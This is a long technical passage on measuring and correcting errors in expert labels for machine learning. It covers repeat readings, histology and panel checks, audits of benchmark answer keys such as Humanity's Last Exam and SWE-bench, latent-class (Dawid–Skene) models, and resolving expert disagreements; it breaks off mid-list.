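Suppose a radiologist labels 100 scans "yes" or "no" for a disease, sees them all again as hidden repeats, and changes 12 answers. Assume that each scan has a single right answer. Let e be the chance of an error on any reading, the same for every scan, and suppose that an error on the first reading makes an error on the second neither more nor less likely. An answer changes when the first reading is wrong and the second right, or the other way round. Each has a probability of e(1 − e), which gives:

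2e(1 − e) = 0.12

e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.12)) / 2 = 0.064

The radiologist is therefore wrong on about 6.4% of readings. That is slightly more than half the share of changed labels, because on a few scans the radiologist makes the same mistake twice and the label stays the same. A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty. The 95% interval for the share of changed labels runs from about 7% to 20%, which corresponds to an error rate of 3.6% to 11%.

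Errors in real labelling are rarely spread evenly across items. Suppose the radiologist always labels 76 of the scans correctly and can only guess at the other 24. About half of the guesses, or 12, will change on the second showing, just as before. But the radiologist is wrong on about 12 scans per reading, nearly twice the calculated rate. Memory has a similar effect, because someone who recalls their first answer may repeat the mistake. In both cases the true error rate is higher than the formula gives, so it is safest to treat 6.4% as a minimum.

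The extreme case is a bias that the expert repeats in every reading. For example, 10 of the 100 scans might show a nodule partly hidden behind the heart, where the radiologist has never learned to look. The radiologist answers "no" both times, so none of these 10 labels changes. The 12 changes then all come from the other 90 scans, and the radiologist is wrong on about 16 scans per reading, but the formula still gives an error rate of 6.4%. More repeats would narrow the interval around 6.4% without correcting the estimate.

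An error rate of 93.6% also solves the equation. A radiologist who misread the form and swapped "yes" and "no" throughout would be wrong about nearly every scan and would still change only 12 answers.

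## Checking expert labels against outside evidence

Repeat readings and comparisons between experts can't expose a mistake that every expert makes every time, such as never looking behind the heart on a chest X-ray. To find one, a project has to compare the labels with evidence other than expert opinion, for example a laboratory test, what later happens to the patient, a mathematical proof, or whether a program works. Such evidence is scarcer than it looks, because experts helped produce much of it.

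### Skin images that models and dermatologists both misread

Dermatologists judge many growths from magnified photographs of the skin. If a growth worries them, they remove some tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. This examination, called histology, is the standard way to confirm skin cancer. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, searched a large public collection for images unusually hard to classify. They trained 25 image-recognition models, using five designs on each of five divisions of the data. All 25 models misclassified the same 823 images. If each model's errors had fallen on images at random, the models would have had at most about three misclassified images in common.

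Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 control images that every model had classified correctly. They worked independently and saw some patient details with each image. The researchers compared the majority's diagnosis with the recorded label and left out images without a majority.

| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
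| Majority diagnosis correct | 45 of 152 (29.6%) | 49 of 74 (66.2%) |
| Majority's agreement with the label (Cohen's kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Dermatologists' agreement with one another (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |

On the control images, the majority vote agreed with the label more than the dermatologists agreed with one another, as a team taking a vote would hope. On the difficult images, the dermatologists agreed with one another more than their majority agreed with the label. Shared errors would produce this reversal, though the two coefficients are not strictly comparable. The majority misdiagnosed all 14 basal cell carcinomas and called 18 of the 58 melanomas harmless moles. A project that relied on these votes would have mislabelled 107 of the 152 images.

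The 29.6% doesn't measure dermatologists' everyday accuracy, because Cino and colleagues deliberately chose images that every model had classified differently from the label. Choosing images that way also picks up any that are mislabelled. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or poor to diagnose easily. The researchers could trace the label's source for 254 of the 823 images, and histology had confirmed 245 of those. Faulty labels could explain some of the apparent errors on the rest.

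### When the check is another expert's opinion

Histology also depends on a pathologist's judgement. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 US pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, using the same four categories as in the repeat-reading study described earlier. The reference diagnoses came from a panel of three internationally recognised breast pathologists, who each read every slide independently and then resolved their disagreements in four full-day meetings.

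The participants matched the panel in 75.3% of 6,900 readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue without atypia and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), but only 48% for atypia.

These figures would be accuracy rates only if the panel was always right. Before their meetings, all three panel members agreed on just 75% of the cases. On atypia, their first readings matched their later consensus 80% of the time. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do. They also substituted the participants' most common answer in the 17 cases where a divided panel had settled on a different diagnosis, and the results barely changed. The disagreement therefore remains whichever group sets the standard, but this test can't establish which group was right.

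Agreement may be higher in a hospital, because participants had one slide per case and could not order extra stains, and the set contained more borderline cases than a normal workload.

A check on expert labels is more informative when it uses information that the labeller lacked. Histology can correct a dermatologist who has only a photograph, because the pathologist examines a tissue sample. The panel that set the reference diagnoses, however, looked at the same slides as the participants. Its members had more experience and could correct one another's oversights, as when two of them missed a tiny area of invasion that the group later confirmed. But a misconception shared by the whole profession would have carried over into the reference diagnoses.

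Machine learning projects can inherit this limit. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* describes a system for telling breast cancer from high-risk growths. Three pathologists set the reference diagnoses by consensus on 240 digital slides, so a perfect score would show only that the system agrees with those pathologists.

### Answer keys in AI tests

Developers measure language models with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. Specialists often write or vet these answers, so the answer key is often a set of expert labels. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe a well-known example, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 public questions. To keep the exam hard, the organisers rejected questions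 that leading models could answer, then sent the rest to reviewers with graduate degrees.

That filter can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. If models can answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those survive. A model that works out the true answer to a faulty question appears to fail it, so all 50 faulty questions may survive too. In that case, the share with wrong answer keys rises from 5% to 21%. Careful review could remove them, but The Decoder reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

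Even a programming benchmark scored by automated tests can depend on expert judgement. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified is a reported fault in open-source software, and a model succeeds if its repair passes a set of tests. Software developers decided what those tests would check, and their aim was to confirm one particular repair rather than to define every acceptable one. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers screen 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 for the benchmark.

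Several teams have since audited these answer keys. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools. Zhai, Wang and colleagues audited the entire exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of the programming problems. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement.

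| Benchmark and auditor | Who checked | Which items | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse | An AI literature-search agent and independent specialists | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | Published research contradicted about 30% of the answers, and about 20% depended on interpretation | FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set |
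| Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues | Outside specialists, AI models and in-house experts | All 2,500 questions | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain | The team released a corrected version |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | At least six engineers per problem, and a second team to confirm any fault | 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently | 59.4% had serious faults | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
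| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI | Five engineers per task, and AI agents with a researcher making the final decision | 286 of 731 tasks, picked by an automated filter | Engineers judged 249 broken, and the agent review 200 | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |

The shares in the table are not comparable, because the items were selected differently in each audit. OpenAI's 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. The company chose problems that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. In one problem, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another, the tests check for three faults, but the description covers only one of them.

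The same choice of problems is a poor way to find tests that accept bad work, because a model that benefits from a lenient test appears to succeed. The filter for SWE-bench Pro also examined each task's instructions and tests, and the engineers found that lenient tests were the most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. They did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any faults in those would raise OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

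The 1,143 revised questions in Humanity's Last Exam include some where the team corrected only the written explanation, which does not affect scoring, so not all of them had wrong answers. The models' scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on the text-only questions changed in this way, and 10 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of that exam, and most of the other models' scores imply almost the same figure. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, ran its own check after the FutureHouse audit and reported an error rate of 18%. The estimates differ partly because auditors covered different questions and had to decide how much doubt makes an answer wrong.

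Zhai's team worked for Alibaba, whose Qwen models are tested on the exam. The team ran models on each question eight times, and reviewers used the results as evidence of whether the answer key was right. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence was strongly associated with faults in the questions, which they take as support for their corrections. This argument is partly circular, because the team had already relied partly on models to identify questions that looked faulty. However, two separate groups of experts proposed each repair, and in-house experts made the final decision.

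Anyone can check some of the corrections without having to trust the team. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Labellers had to say how often the second model accepts a piece when both are the same model. The answer in the key was less than 1, because of tiny differences in how hardware carries out the calculations. Under the algorithm, the probability of acceptance is the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to the piece, capped at 1. Identical models give a ratio of 1, so the answer is exactly 1. This proof applies only to the algorithm in theory, and the original specialist, who was describing real machines, may have been right about those.

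### Outcomes that are missing or answer another question

A later outcome is useful for checking expert labels because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but biopsy results exist only for patients whose scans looked suspicious. *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy* compared imaging with tissue results in 766 breast biopsies. After setting aside 46 lesions of uncertain potential, the researchers found a true conflict in 13 cases (1.7%). These results are good evidence about suspicious scans, but provide almost none about scans that radiologists passed as healthy.

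Suppose radiologists send 100 of 1,000 patients for biopsy and 60 of them have cancer, while 20 of the other 900 also have cancer. The biopsies will reveal the 40 false alarms but none of the 20 misses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the expert's decision determines whether anyone records the outcome.

Treatment also hides outcomes, because surgeons remove most DCIS and hardly anyone learns how it would have developed if left alone. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* (Ma, Semsarian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the available evidence. In one US database, only 1,650 of 85,982 patients with DCIS had neither surgery nor radiotherapy. Untreated patients may differ from the rest in ways that affect their health, and the reviewers rated every original study of this kind as having a high risk of bias.

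Even a complete set of outcomes may not match what the expert was asked to judge. In another study in the review, 8.6% of 1,286 patients who had no surgery or radiotherapy for DCIS developed invasive cancer in the same breast, over a median follow-up of five and a half years. A diagnosis of DCIS records what the cells look like, and some of these lesions would never cause harm, so a project that took later invasive cancer as the correct answer would wrongly mark more than 90% of those diagnoses as mistakes. That outcome is a suitable standard for a model that predicts invasive cancer, but not for one that recognises DCIS.

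An expert's judgement can also cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, their prediction will count as correct when the patient dies. Similarly, the physician with unwashed hands infected the patients he predicted would develop typhoid.

### Combining outcomes with consistent decisions

When outcome data are incomplete and experts are fallible, a project might use each source to fill gaps in the other. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed a method for doing this in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* and tried it on a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports a social worker should investigate, with help from a county model that predicts whether a child will end up in foster care. Foster care placement is a serious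 outcome and easy to record, but a child can be at risk without needing to leave home. Placement data are also missing for every call that nobody investigated.

The method needs only one expert's decision per case, and works as follows.

1. Train a model to predict what the expert decided from the details on record.
2. Select the cases for which this model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%.
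3. Calculate how each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and repeat this for every expert. Drop cases where the prediction depends heavily on one or a few people.
4. Use the experts' decision as the label for the cases that remain, and the recorded outcome for all the others.

A final model then learns from the mixed labels. The third step matters because experts don't receive cases at random. If one person takes all the night calls, a confident prediction about night calls may reflect only that person's habits.

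De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on 46,544 calls. A model trained only on foster care placements gave too little priority to calls that led to support services or in which the investigator judged the allegation well founded. Training on the mixed labels improved precision on both and preserved performance on foster care placements. These extra measures are also partly expert judgements, because social workers decide whether an allegation is well founded and whether to offer help. The measures exist only for investigated calls.

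The method assumes that experts who decide consistently are right. Historical decisions can't confirm this, because shared prejudice and shared knowledge both produce consistent records. To see what would happen if the assumption failed, De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated 20 experts choosing which emergency patients needed priority. They defined the patients' true needs themselves, so they could measure each model's AUC against them.

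| Simulated experts | Model trained on outcomes only | Model trained on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guess in one group of patients, accurate in the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method handled quite severe bias as long as some experts, or some decisions, went against it. An 80% rejection rate was below the 95% threshold, so the model did not reproduce it. When every expert rejected every woman, the method treated their agreement as knowledge, and the result was far worse than ignoring the experts.

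De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the two models select people from different groups. In the disastrous case, adding the experts' decisions shifted the gap between women and men by 0.588, compared with 0.104 to 0.210 in the other biased cases. A large shift is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove bias, because the outcomes may already have been unfair. Investigating a small random sample of the calls that workers consistently dismiss would provide more direct evidence.

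### Choosing which labels to check

Biopsies, investigations and expert audits cost too much to apply to every label. A sensible rule is to sort labels into those with a warning sign and those without, check a random sample from each group, and spend more of the budget where a wrong label is more likely or would do more harm.

Experts' own doubts are a warning sign that is easy to collect. In Elmore's study, pathologists matched the panel in 81% of the readings they considered easy and 62% of those they considered difficult. Another warning sign is a confident model prediction that contradicts the label, and auditors found many of the faulty benchmark items this way. Such a contradiction doesn't by itself prove the label wrong. On Cino's difficult images, the models were wrong, and tissue evidence supported most of the labels that the researchers could trace.

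Neither sign will reveal an error that confident experts and models share, so the team also has to check labels that nobody doubts. In the example below, it has 10,000 labels and can check 300 of them.

| | Labels | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 1,000 | 150 | 45 (30%) | 300 |
| No warning sign | 9,000 | 150 | 3 (2%) | 180 |
| All labels | 10,000 | 300 | 48 | 480 (4.8%) |

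The team checked doubtful labels far more intensively than the others, so dividing the 48 errors found by the 300 labels checked would give an error rate of 16%, more than three times too high. If the team had checked only the doubtful labels, it would have missed an estimated 180 errors, over a third of the total.

The team can rank labels for further checking by multiplying the chance that each label is wrong by the harm the error would do, then dividing by the cost of the check. Suppose missing a melanoma is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. A "harmless" label that no one has questioned, with a 2% chance of hiding a melanoma, then scores 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 before dividing by cost. A doubtful "melanoma" label with a 30% chance of being a false alarm scores 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If the checks cost the same, the team should check the "harmless" label first, even though no one has questioned it.

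Some labels have no test result to check them against. Doctors can't justify taking biopsies from healthy-looking patients just to test a dataset, but a team can often find out which of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within the next year or two. If it can't, it should state that its error rate covers only the patients who had a biopsy.

The estimate for undoubted labels is rough because it rests on only three errors. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%, or roughly 40 to 520 wrong labels among the 9,000. Even if the team had found no errors in those 150 checks, the true rate could still be about 2%.

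## Estimating each expert's errors without an answer key

Most labels in a collection will never be checked by biopsy or audit. But if several experts have labelled the same items, a team can estimate how often each one is wrong by comparing their answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method for this that statisticians still use and extend.

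Their data came from five anaesthetists who used a standard form about each of 45 patients to rate the patient's health before surgery from 1 to 4. One anaesthetist rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four did so once, which gave 315 ratings with no answer key to check them against.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, label the same scans "yes" or "no" for a disease. A and B give the same label on 77% of scans, A and C on 67%, and B and C on 60%. If they make their mistakes independently, the most likely explanation is that A makes the fewest, because experts who are usually right will usually agree, and independent mistakes fall on the same scan only by chance.

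The Dawid–Skene model makes this reasoning precise with three assumptions:

- Each item has one true class, and each class makes up some share of the collection.
- Each expert has a table of error rates. For every true class, it gives the probability that the expert will choose each possible label. With yes-or-no labels, the table comes down to sensitivity (the share of true cases the expert labels "yes") and specificity (the share of healthy cases the expert labels "no").
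- Once the true class is known, one expert's label gives no further information about another's. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

The model still assumes, as the oracle assumption does, that every item has one true label, but it allows experts to make errors. These tables can represent an anaesthetist who never confuses a 1 with a 4 but often rates a 3 as a 2, whereas a kappa summarises a whole group in one figure.

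### One round of the calculation

The true classes would be easy to estimate if the error rates were known, and the error rates would be easy to count if the true classes were known. The procedure, called expectation-maximisation or EM, alternates between the two. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, set out the steps:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
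2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each expert gives each label to items of each class. This fills in the error tables. Count the share of items in each class as well.
3. Use these figures to calculate a new probability of each class for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the example, suppose step 2 has put the share of scans with the disease at 20%. A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, B has 0.70 and 0.80, and C has 0.60 and 0.70. On one scan, A says "yes" and the other two say "no". For step 3, the team multiplies the starting share by the probability of each expert's answer, once assuming the disease is present and once assuming it is absent.

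| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A says "yes" | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| B says "no" | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C says "no" | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.0228 | 0.00896 |

The probability of disease is the first product divided by the sum of both:

0.0228 / (0.0228 + 0.00896) = 0.72

The estimated label is therefore "yes", although the majority said "no". A's answer outweighs the other two because A hardly ever says "yes" to a healthy scan. A's "yes" is 47.5 times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent, while B's "no" is only 2.7 times as likely if the disease is absent, and C's 1.75 times.

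In the next round, this scan counts as 0.72 of a diseased scan and 0.28 of a healthy one. B labelled it "no", so the team adds 0.72 of a missed case and 0.28 of a correct negative to B's table. To get B's new sensitivity, the team adds up the probabilities of disease for the scans B labelled "yes" and divides by the sum of the probabilities for all the scans B labelled.

With these error rates, the estimated label matches A's on every scan. Even when A says "no" and both of the others say "yes", the probability of disease is only 8%. Because the team is in effect following A alone, a small error in A's estimated specificity matters a great deal. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.98, the 72% would fall to 50%.

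### When experts' errors are related

Suppose C never looked at that scan and copied B's answer. C's "no" then adds no information, and leaving it out gives:

0.057 / (0.057 + 0.0128) = 0.82

The model still multiplies by C's figures, which counts B's opinion twice and gives 72%. If C copied B on every scan, C's true error rates would match B's, and the calculation would give 63%. Repeating the loop would probably make things worse, because B and C's perfect agreement would look like evidence that both are accurate.

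Few experts copy each other outright, but their errors can be related for other reasons. Two radiologists may have had the same teacher or seen the same software suggestion, or a lesion may be so faint that everyone tends to miss it.

Patient 12 in the anaesthetists' data is a mild case of this problem. The first anaesthetist rated the patient 2 on all three occasions, while the other four gave ratings of 3, 3, 4 and 3. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model and found that class 2 was the most probable answer, though with considerable uncertainty. The model treats the first anaesthetist's three ratings as independent, as if they came from three different doctors. If the first anaesthetist misread the same thing on the form each time, the model counted one person's mistake three times against single ratings from four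 colleagues.

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to give the same result in patients with the disease. The mathematics is the same if the four tests are four experts. A model that assumed independence, fitted to more than 470,000 simulated datasets, typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests by about 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of cases. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was.

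Analysts often look for this problem by comparing the correlation between each pair of experts with the correlation the fitted model predicts. In the simulations, this check identified the right pair only 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests 65% of the time. Two other common checks did no better at finding the right pair. A likely reason is that fitting the model shifted the estimated truth towards whatever the related tests agreed on, which left the agreement between the other two unexplained.

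Other models allow for related errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) evaluated one family of these models in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* and describe two established alternatives as difficult to implement. The analyst also needs some idea of which errors are related. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that this is not always clear.

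A team usually knows more about its experts than these checks can recover from the labels, including who trained together, who shares an office and who saw the software's suggestions. It can keep experts from seeing one another's answers, then refit the model without one member of any suspicious pair and see how many labels change.

### Mistakes that most experts share

Suppose 200 of 1,000 scans show the disease, but 60 of those are early cases that nobody in the profession has learned to recognise. A, B and C say "yes" to those 60 scans only as often as to healthy ones. For the other 140, their sensitivities are still 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60.

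The labels then look exactly like those from a collection in which only 140 scans show the disease. The model will estimate that 14% of scans are diseased and that A's sensitivity is 0.95. In fact, 20% are diseased, and A detects about 134 of the 200 cases, or 67%. No number of extra labels from the same experts would correct these estimates, because both collections would keep producing the same patterns of answers.

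Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to dental X-rays that five dentists had labelled healthy or decayed. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. By the model's estimates, the first four dentists were highly accurate on healthy teeth and the fifth much less so, which makes most of those 789 reports false alarms. That may well be right, but the same labels could have come from a fifth dentist who recognised early decay that the other four missed. Only examining the teeth could show which explanation is correct.

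The model therefore estimates each expert's accuracy relative to a pattern the experts share. If most of them make the same mistake, the most accurate expert will appear to be the worst. The labels alone also don't determine which class is which, because the model fits them just as well if "diseased" and "healthy" are swapped and every expert is usually wrong. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones ruled out the swapped solution in advance by requiring every test to do at least as well as chance.

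If a team has outside evidence for some of the scans, such as biopsy results, it can hold the true class of those scans fixed throughout the loop, so that part of each error table comes from a direct count.

### How many overlapping labels the model needs

Two experts are too few to estimate each expert's errors. Their yes-or-no answers form four patterns, and because the shares of the four must add up to 100%, the labels provide only three independent figures. The model has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of items with the disease.

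| Experts | Figures the labels supply | Unknowns | Left over for testing the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | None (no unique answer) |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

With three experts, the model can produce an answer, but no data are left to test whether its assumptions fit. With four, the six spare figures allow a test, but they are too few to estimate every possible relationship between the experts' errors. Four experts form six pairs, and each pair's errors could be related on diseased scans, healthy scans or both, which adds twelve unknowns.

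Some items need at least three labels, though not every expert has to label every item. If every item has exactly two labels, many combinations of disease rate and error rates will fit the labels equally well, however the team rotates the pairs of experts.

Even with three labels per item, a team needs many items to estimate an expert's errors precisely. If the true classes were known, estimating a sensitivity of 0.70 to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 diseased scans, or about 400 scans in total if 20% show the disease. Estimating it to within 5 points would take about 1,600 scans in total. Not knowing the true classes adds uncertainty, so these figures are minimums.

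More categories require even more data. On the anaesthetists' four-point scale, the five error tables contain 60 independent numbers and the class proportions add three more, all estimated from 45 patients. Only about three of those patients belonged to class 4.

An estimated error probability of zero can override most of the ratings. In the 1979 analysis, patient 2 received five 3s and two 4s but was put in class 4. The second anaesthetist had given a 4 to only three patients, including this one, and the procedure put all three in class 4. So the estimated probability that this anaesthetist would rate a class-3 patient as a 4 was exactly zero. Because the method multiplies the probabilities of all the ratings, that zero ruled out class 3 regardless of the other ratings.

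Pullin and colleagues avoid such zeros with a Bayesian version of the model, which combines the data with a starting assumption. They assume that each expert is right about 60% of the time and that every kind of mistake is possible, and they give this assumption the weight of roughly eight imaginary ratings for each true class. In their version, patient 2 has a 98% probability of belonging to class 3. The two analyses put four of the 45 patients in different classes, so the choice of fitting method can decide the label when a dataset is this small. The Bayesian version is safer because it usually shows which labels are in doubt, and here it left almost no doubt about 40 of the patients.

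The extra work may not improve the labels much. McCluskey and colleagues compared EM with a majority vote while varying the number of labellers, their expertise, the number of categories and the number of items. EM was likely to do better only under certain combinations of these conditions, and in many cases it made no major difference. If three experts are about equally good and tend to make the same kinds of mistake, there are few differences between them for a model to use in weighting them by accuracy.

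### One shared truth or several

The basic Dawid–Skene model does not account for items that are hard for everyone, or for experts who disagree because each has a defensible reading. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that covers both. It draws on survey research and psychological testing, where statisticians have long separated a person's true answer from the errors in recording it.

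The framework first supposes that each item has one true label. The chance that a labeller gets it right then depends on three things:

- **item difficulty**, which affects everyone who labels the item
- **the labeller's stable tendencies**, such as a lack of training in one area or a habit of favouring one answer
- **momentary lapses**, such as those caused by tiredness or distraction

In a second version, each labeller has their own true answer for each item, made up of a shared interpretation and a personal departure from it. A labeller makes an error only when their label doesn't express their own considered view.

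Chew and colleagues decide which version suits a task by looking at which labels people accept when they review one another's work. If there is one shared truth, acceptance should depend mainly on the item, because some items confuse everybody. If there are several truths, acceptance should depend mainly on who wrote the label and on the pairing of writer and reviewer, because people who read items the same way will accept each other's answers.

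They tried this on 500 items from VariErr, a dataset for natural language inference, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a labeller might have to decide whether "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies that he is performing for an audience. Four people labelled every item and explained each answer in writing. Two months later, the same four reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were, and judged whether each made sense.

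Chew and colleagues fitted three statistical models. The first counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus, the label that won the most approval in the review. The second counted a label as wrong if its own writer later rejected the explanation. The third predicted whether a given reviewer would accept a given label. The figures below give each source's contribution as a standard deviation on the log-odds scale. With a value of 0.74, for example, the odds of an error are roughly twice as high for an item one standard deviation harder than average.

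| Source of variation | Differs from consensus | Writer rejects own explanation | Reviewer accepts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Person who labelled | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Person who reviewed | – | same person | 1.08 |
| Pairing of the two | – | – | 0.48 |
| Trial | 0.22 | – | – |

Ambiguity was by far the best predictor of whether a labeller would depart from the consensus. For a typical labeller, the model's estimates imply an error rate of about 6% on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones. But Chew and colleagues classed an item as ambiguous if the reviewers had accepted more than one label for it, so the link is partly a result of the definition. Sentence length and shared vocabulary predicted almost nothing. When errors were instead measured against the labellers' own later judgements, they were slightly less common on ambiguous items, which suggests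 that people stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits separate truths better than a single one, but the third column supports this only weakly. By their criterion, the labellers and the pairings should have contributed far more than the items, but they contributed less. The reviewers contributed the most, and a reviewer may reject more explanations just because they are stricter about loose wording. The pairings also include people reviewing their own work. If they accepted their own explanations more readily than other people's, that alone would produce some of the 0.48. The results look more like a mixture of the two versions, which Chew and colleagues expect to be common in practice.

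The two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label. The second also considers whether the labeller still accepted the explanation for it, so a label that differs from the consensus counts as correct if the labeller later rejected its explanation. Because nobody labelled an item twice, the figure for trials does not measure momentary lapses.

Four people are also too few to estimate reliably how much labellers differ. Even if the study had measured each person's tendency perfectly, a standard deviation of 1.19 among four people would be compatible with a population standard deviation anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.4. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task, and that patterns of agreement between labellers don't prove that several answers are valid. Specialists and novices might each agree among themselves because only one group knows the answer.

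VariErr's labellers were judging sentences, and nobody has yet shown that radiologists or engineers would produce similar figures. But a team of experts could improve on the design by all labelling the same items and reviewing one another's answers anonymously. Some items would also appear twice, without the experts being told, to measure lapses, which VariErr does not do.

### When a table of pairwise agreement is enough

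Many teams only need to know whether one expert is working differently from the rest, not to have an error table for each expert. A table of raw agreement can show such a difference in a few minutes. In this example, four engineers have labelled the same 200 weld photographs.

| | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 | Engineer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 2 | 91% | | |
| Engineer 3 | 90% | 92% | |
| Engineer 4 | 74% | 75% | 73% |

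The team can see without a statistical model that engineer 4 differs from the other engineers. They can then check whether nearly all of engineer 4's disagreements go in the same direction, which would suggest that engineer 4 uses a different threshold.

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) found that people whose decisions resembled other people's tended to be more accurate. It studied yes-or-no decisions in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge. The Dawid–Skene model uses the same principle and has the same weakness, which is that someone who disagrees with the others may be right. Engineer 4, for example, may be the only one who has learned to spot a certain kind of crack. A low figure is therefore a reason to check that engineer's labels, but not enough reason to discard them.

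A simple table is also the better choice when there are only two experts or the overlap is under about a hundred items. It is less useful when experts have labelled different parts of the collection, because someone who received the hard items will appear to agree less with the others. The full model is worth fitting if the team has several hundred items with three or more labels each and its experts differ widely in skill. The items on which the model's answer differs from the majority's are worth checking first, since those are the only labels the model has changed.

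## Settling disagreements between experts

Suppose three radiologists read the same chest X-ray, and one reports a broken rib that the other two don't mention. If the dataset allows only one label per scan, someone has to choose it. A majority vote would give "no fracture". A senior radiologist could rule either way. If the three readers discuss the scan, the other two may look at the rib again and change their minds. The project could also store all three answers and let whoever uses the data decide.

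Voting combines experts' answers without using their reasons, and so does a statistical model that gives some experts more weight. In a discussion, an expert who saw a fracture the others missed can show it to them, but a confident expert can also talk the others out of a correct answer.

### Retina specialists before and after discussion

Diabetes can damage the retina. Doctors grade this damage from photographs of the back of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs independently. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed. Of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade fully, they agreed on a grade of moderate or worse for 210.

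Working alone, each specialist graded between 74% and 82% of those 210 images as moderate or worse. Their majority vote caught 88%. Discussion added the remaining 25 images and removed 10 others that the majority had wrongly included by the final standard. Across all five grades, discussion changed the majority's answer on 113 images, 97 of them to a more severe grade. A majority vote overrules a specialist who notices a tiny lesion when the other two overlook it.

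Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. Their majority vote caught 84% of the 210 and differed from the settled grade on 193 images overall. A retina specialist went through these and gave a likely reason for each:

- In 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels. This nearly always made their grade too low.
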